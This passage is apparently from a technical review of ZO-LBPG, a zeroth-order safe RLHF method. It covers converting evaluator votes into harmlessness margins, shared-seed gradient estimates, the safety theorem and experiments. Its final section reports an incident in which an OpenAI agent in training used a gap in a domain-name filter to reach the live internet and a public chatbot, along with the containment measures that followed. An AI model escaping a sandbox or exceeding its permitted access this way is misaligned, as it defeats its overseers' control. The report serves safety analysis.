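Chen and colleagues assume that each evaluator accepts an answer with probability σ(x), where x is the amount by which the answer exceeds the harmlessness threshold. If a share p̂ of the evaluators vote yes, the estimate of x is ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)). An even split puts the answer exactly at the threshold, and 73% yes votes put it about 1 point above. The policy's margin is the average over many answers.

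The algorithm has to make this conversion separately for each answer. If one answer is 3 points above the threshold and another is 1 point below, their average margin is 1. Evaluators accept the first 95% of the time and the second 27%. Pooling the votes gives an acceptance rate of 61%, which converts to a margin of only 0.45. Several people must therefore judge every answer, which accounts for a large part of the resources the method needs.

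A unanimous vote would convert to an infinite margin. Earlier methods avoid this by cutting off extreme vote shares before converting them, whereas ZO-LBPG continues the conversion curve as a straight line beyond a certain point. With M evaluators, the systematic error is at most proportional to 1/M. Using more evaluators for each answer reduces this error, but collecting more answers does not.

### Two answers from one random seed

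The pairwise votes convert to differences in return in the same way. For each pair, ZO-LBPG draws a random direction v of length 1 and changes the weights by μv, where μ is small. If the policy has D trainable weights, the gradient estimate is

(D/μ) × the average of (difference in return) × v

This estimate is called *zeroth-order* because it uses only the function's values, not its derivatives. The same formula applies to helpfulness and to each harmlessness score.

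The factor D/μ magnifies all the noise, most of which comes from the random choice of words. Suppose the policy's first word is "yes" with probability 0.60 and the trial policy's is "yes" with probability 0.62. If each draws its own random number, their first words differ 48% of the time, almost always for reasons unrelated to the change in weights. ZO-LBPG gives both policies the same random number u between 0 and 1. The policy writes "yes" if u is below 0.60, and the trial policy writes it if u is below 0.62. Their first words differ only if u falls between these values, which happens 2% of the time. The rest of their answers also stay identical until a random number falls in a range where the two policies choose different words.

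Halving μ doubles this part of the variance with a shared seed, but would quadruple it with separate seeds. The difference matters because trial policies near a limit must use a small μ to stay safe.

The learner must also use a new direction for each pair, so that the average estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of pairs grows. Earlier zeroth-order methods for RLHF used a single direction for a whole update, which gives the right gradient only on average over many updates. For example, if the true gradient is (1, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the estimate is 2 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96), however many pairs the learner collects. This estimate points more along the second weight, which has no effect, than along the first, so it can't be used to certify an update.

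### How uncertainty shortens the step

ZO-LBPG uses LB-SGD's step rule, including its confidence bounds on margins and slopes. Suppose the measured margin is 0.17 with an error allowance of 0.14, the measured slope is 0.2 with an error allowance of 0.1, and the curvature bound M is 1. The rule uses the lower bound on the margin, 0.03, and the upper bound on the slope, 0.3, which limits the step to 0.039. The limit would be 0.21 if the rule used the measured values.

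The lower bound also replaces the margin in the barrier's gradient. With η = 0.05, this raises the factor η/margin from 0.29 to 1.7, so the policy turns away from the limit earlier. A learner with noisy measurements therefore settles farther from the limit than one with precise measurements, and gets less reward.

The learner can keep all trial policies safe with a separate rule, which is to make μ small compared with the smallest margin. If a margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, then at a trial policy a distance μ from the current policy, it is at most Lμ smaller.

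### The theorem

Chen and colleagues make the same main assumptions as Ni and Kamgarpour, and they also assume that the voting curve σ is known. Then, with probability at least 1 − mδ′ for m updates, two things hold throughout the run:

- Every policy π_i has margins of at least cη.
- Every trial policy has margins of at least cη/2.

Here η is the barrier parameter, ℓ is again the rate at which some direction improves all the small margins, and for k constraints

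c = 1.5 × ( ℓ / (18kL) )^k

The rate ℓ can't exceed L, so c is at most 1/12 for one constraint and about 0.00001 for three. The final policy comes close to the best safe one, with error terms similar to those for LB-SGD.

As with LB-SGD, the learner must estimate the margins to within about ε² to finish within ε of the best return, while the gradients only need an accuracy of about ε. The margins need more accuracy because the barrier's push, η × slope/margin, is divided by the margin, which can be small. If the margin and η are both 0.01 and the slope is 1, the push is 1. Overestimating the slope by 0.001 raises the push to 1.001, while underestimating the margin by 0.001 raises it to 1.11, an increase about a hundred times as large.

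Fortunately, the margins come from the current policy's own answers, without any perturbation, so their price doesn't depend on the number of weights. The gradients are less demanding, but their price rises steeply with D. Up to constants and logarithms, the totals are:

| | For the margins | For the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1/ε⁶ | D³/ε⁵ |
| Human judgments | 1/ε⁸ | D⁵/ε⁷ |

The number of judgments has an extra factor of 1/ε² because many people must vote on each answer. Halving ε multiplies the number of judgments needed for the margins by 256.

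Chen and colleagues describe the leading terms as independent of the number of weights, which is correct only once ε falls below 1/D⁵. Above that threshold, the D⁵ term is larger. With only eight weights, the threshold is already 0.00003, so at any accuracy a developer would realistically ask for, the number of weights determines the bound.

### Three constraints in a small simulated problem

The first experiment uses a random decision problem with six states, three actions, three harmlessness constraints and 18 weights. Helpful actions tend to be less harmless. The baseline chooses actions uniformly at random, which gives it margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26 and a return of 3.87. The best safe policy has a return of 5.31, while the best policy without constraints has a return of 5.88 but violates all three constraints.

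Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a primal-dual method that also learns from judgments and guarantees safety only on average. Each ran ten times for 2,000 updates, once with 64 simulated evaluators per question and once with 8 evaluators and smaller batches:

| Method | Evaluators | Policies π_i over a limit | Worst margin of any π_i | Worst margin of any trial policy | Final shortfall in return |
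|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 64 | 0% | +0.081 | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | 8 | 0% | +0.127 | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 64 | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 8 | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZPGPD-HF's average margin in the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts. Every step-size setting that Chen and colleagues tried put between 33% and 83% of policies over a limit, so one unlucky choice does not explain the results. Noise is not the main cause either, since giving ZPGPD-HF the shared seeds lowered the share of policies over a limit only from 66.6% to 64.1%.

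Staying safe substantially reduced ZO-LBPG's reward. It closed about 60% of the gap between the baseline and the best safe policy with the larger amount of data, and about 35% with the smaller. Better gradient estimates reduced the shortfall in reward. With 64 evaluators, it fell from 0.58 to 0.48 when the number of pairs doubled, and rose to 0.65 when the two answers in a pair used separate seeds.

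The true margin of every policy is known in the simulation, so the zeros in the table are exact. But they are not evidence for the theorem, because the runs used error allowances based on the spread of the data instead of the theorem's constants. With 64 evaluators, the theorem's formula gives an allowance of more than 1,200 on each margin, although no margin in this problem can exceed 3.7. Most of that allowance comes from the worst case for converting votes, where evaluators are almost unanimous.

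The runs used a curvature bound M of 0.5, five times the largest curvature measured along them. That measurement isn't available before training starts, and Ni and Kamgarpour's formula for softmax policies would give an M of about 89. The theorem would also require a perturbation size μ below a millionth, but the runs kept μ at 0.05 or higher. The runs also set δ′ to 0.05 for each update, which makes the bound 1 − mδ′ equal to −99 over 2,000 updates.

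### Eight weights of a language model

The second experiment uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with about three billion weights. Chen and colleagues froze these weights and added eight trainable ones, two at each of four places in the model, to shift its internal activity. One weight in each pair shifts the activity along a direction that separates safe from unsafe answers in a public data set, and the other along a direction that separates more helpful from less helpful ones. When the directions were taken from the model's own weight matrices instead, helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed, even when almost every answer did.

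There is one constraint, and the baseline's margin is about 0.89. The reward and cost models published by Dai and colleagues supply hidden scores, from which the experiment simulates the votes of 256 evaluators per question. The learners see only the votes. The table covers 300 updates, in three runs for each constrained method and one run without the constraint:

| Method | Policies with a negative estimated margin | Lowest estimated margin | Average helpfulness, last 100 updates |
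|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| No constraint | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39. ZPGPD-HF gained more than ZO-LBPG. Part of that gain came from unsafe policies, but its safe policies alone averaged 2.86. ZO-LBPG's margin fell from 0.89 and settled near 0.17, about one error allowance from the limit. More precise margin estimates would therefore have let ZO-LBPG move closer to the limit.

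These margins are estimates with a standard error of about 0.05, so an estimate of +0.025 is not enough on its own to establish that the policy was safe. It isn't alarming either, because if all 900 policies in the three runs had a true margin of 0.17, we would expect noise of this size to make the lowest estimate about 0.01. Of ZPGPD-HF's policies, 31.3% were below zero by more than two standard errors, so most of its violations are real.

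The evidence about the trial policies is weaker. Each generated a single answer, and Chen and colleagues could check only the average margin of the 512 trial policies in an update. That average was never significantly negative for ZO-LBPG, but it would not reveal a few unsafe trial policies among hundreds of safe ones.

The evaluators are simulated and follow the assumed voting curve exactly. Real evaluators may misunderstand a question or share a blind spot, and their votes would then convert to the wrong margins. Training just eight weights also takes about 157 million judgments per run, half for the margins and half for the gradients. By the theorem's scaling, 16 weights would need up to 32 times as many judgments for the gradients, so this approach is a long way from training a full language model.

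The limit itself also permits harmful answers, because Dai and colleagues replaced a limit on every answer with a limit on the average. If nine in ten of a policy's answers are 0.3 above the threshold and the tenth is 1 below it, the average margin is 0.17, the same as ZO-LBPG's, but one in ten answers is still unacceptable. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to the stricter definition, in which an answer is safe only if its own cost is at most zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two more methods that replace the average, one with a high-confidence guarantee and the other with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs.

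### Containment in place of a certificate

An intermediate policy can do more harm if it controls software tools than if it only writes answers for evaluators. In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training on a search task got onto the public internet, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It used a gap in the domain-name filter to reach a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested the system. It now trains these models without live internet access, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that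 can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures limit what a policy in training can reach and how long it can run after someone notices a problem, but they don't certify anything about the policy itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".
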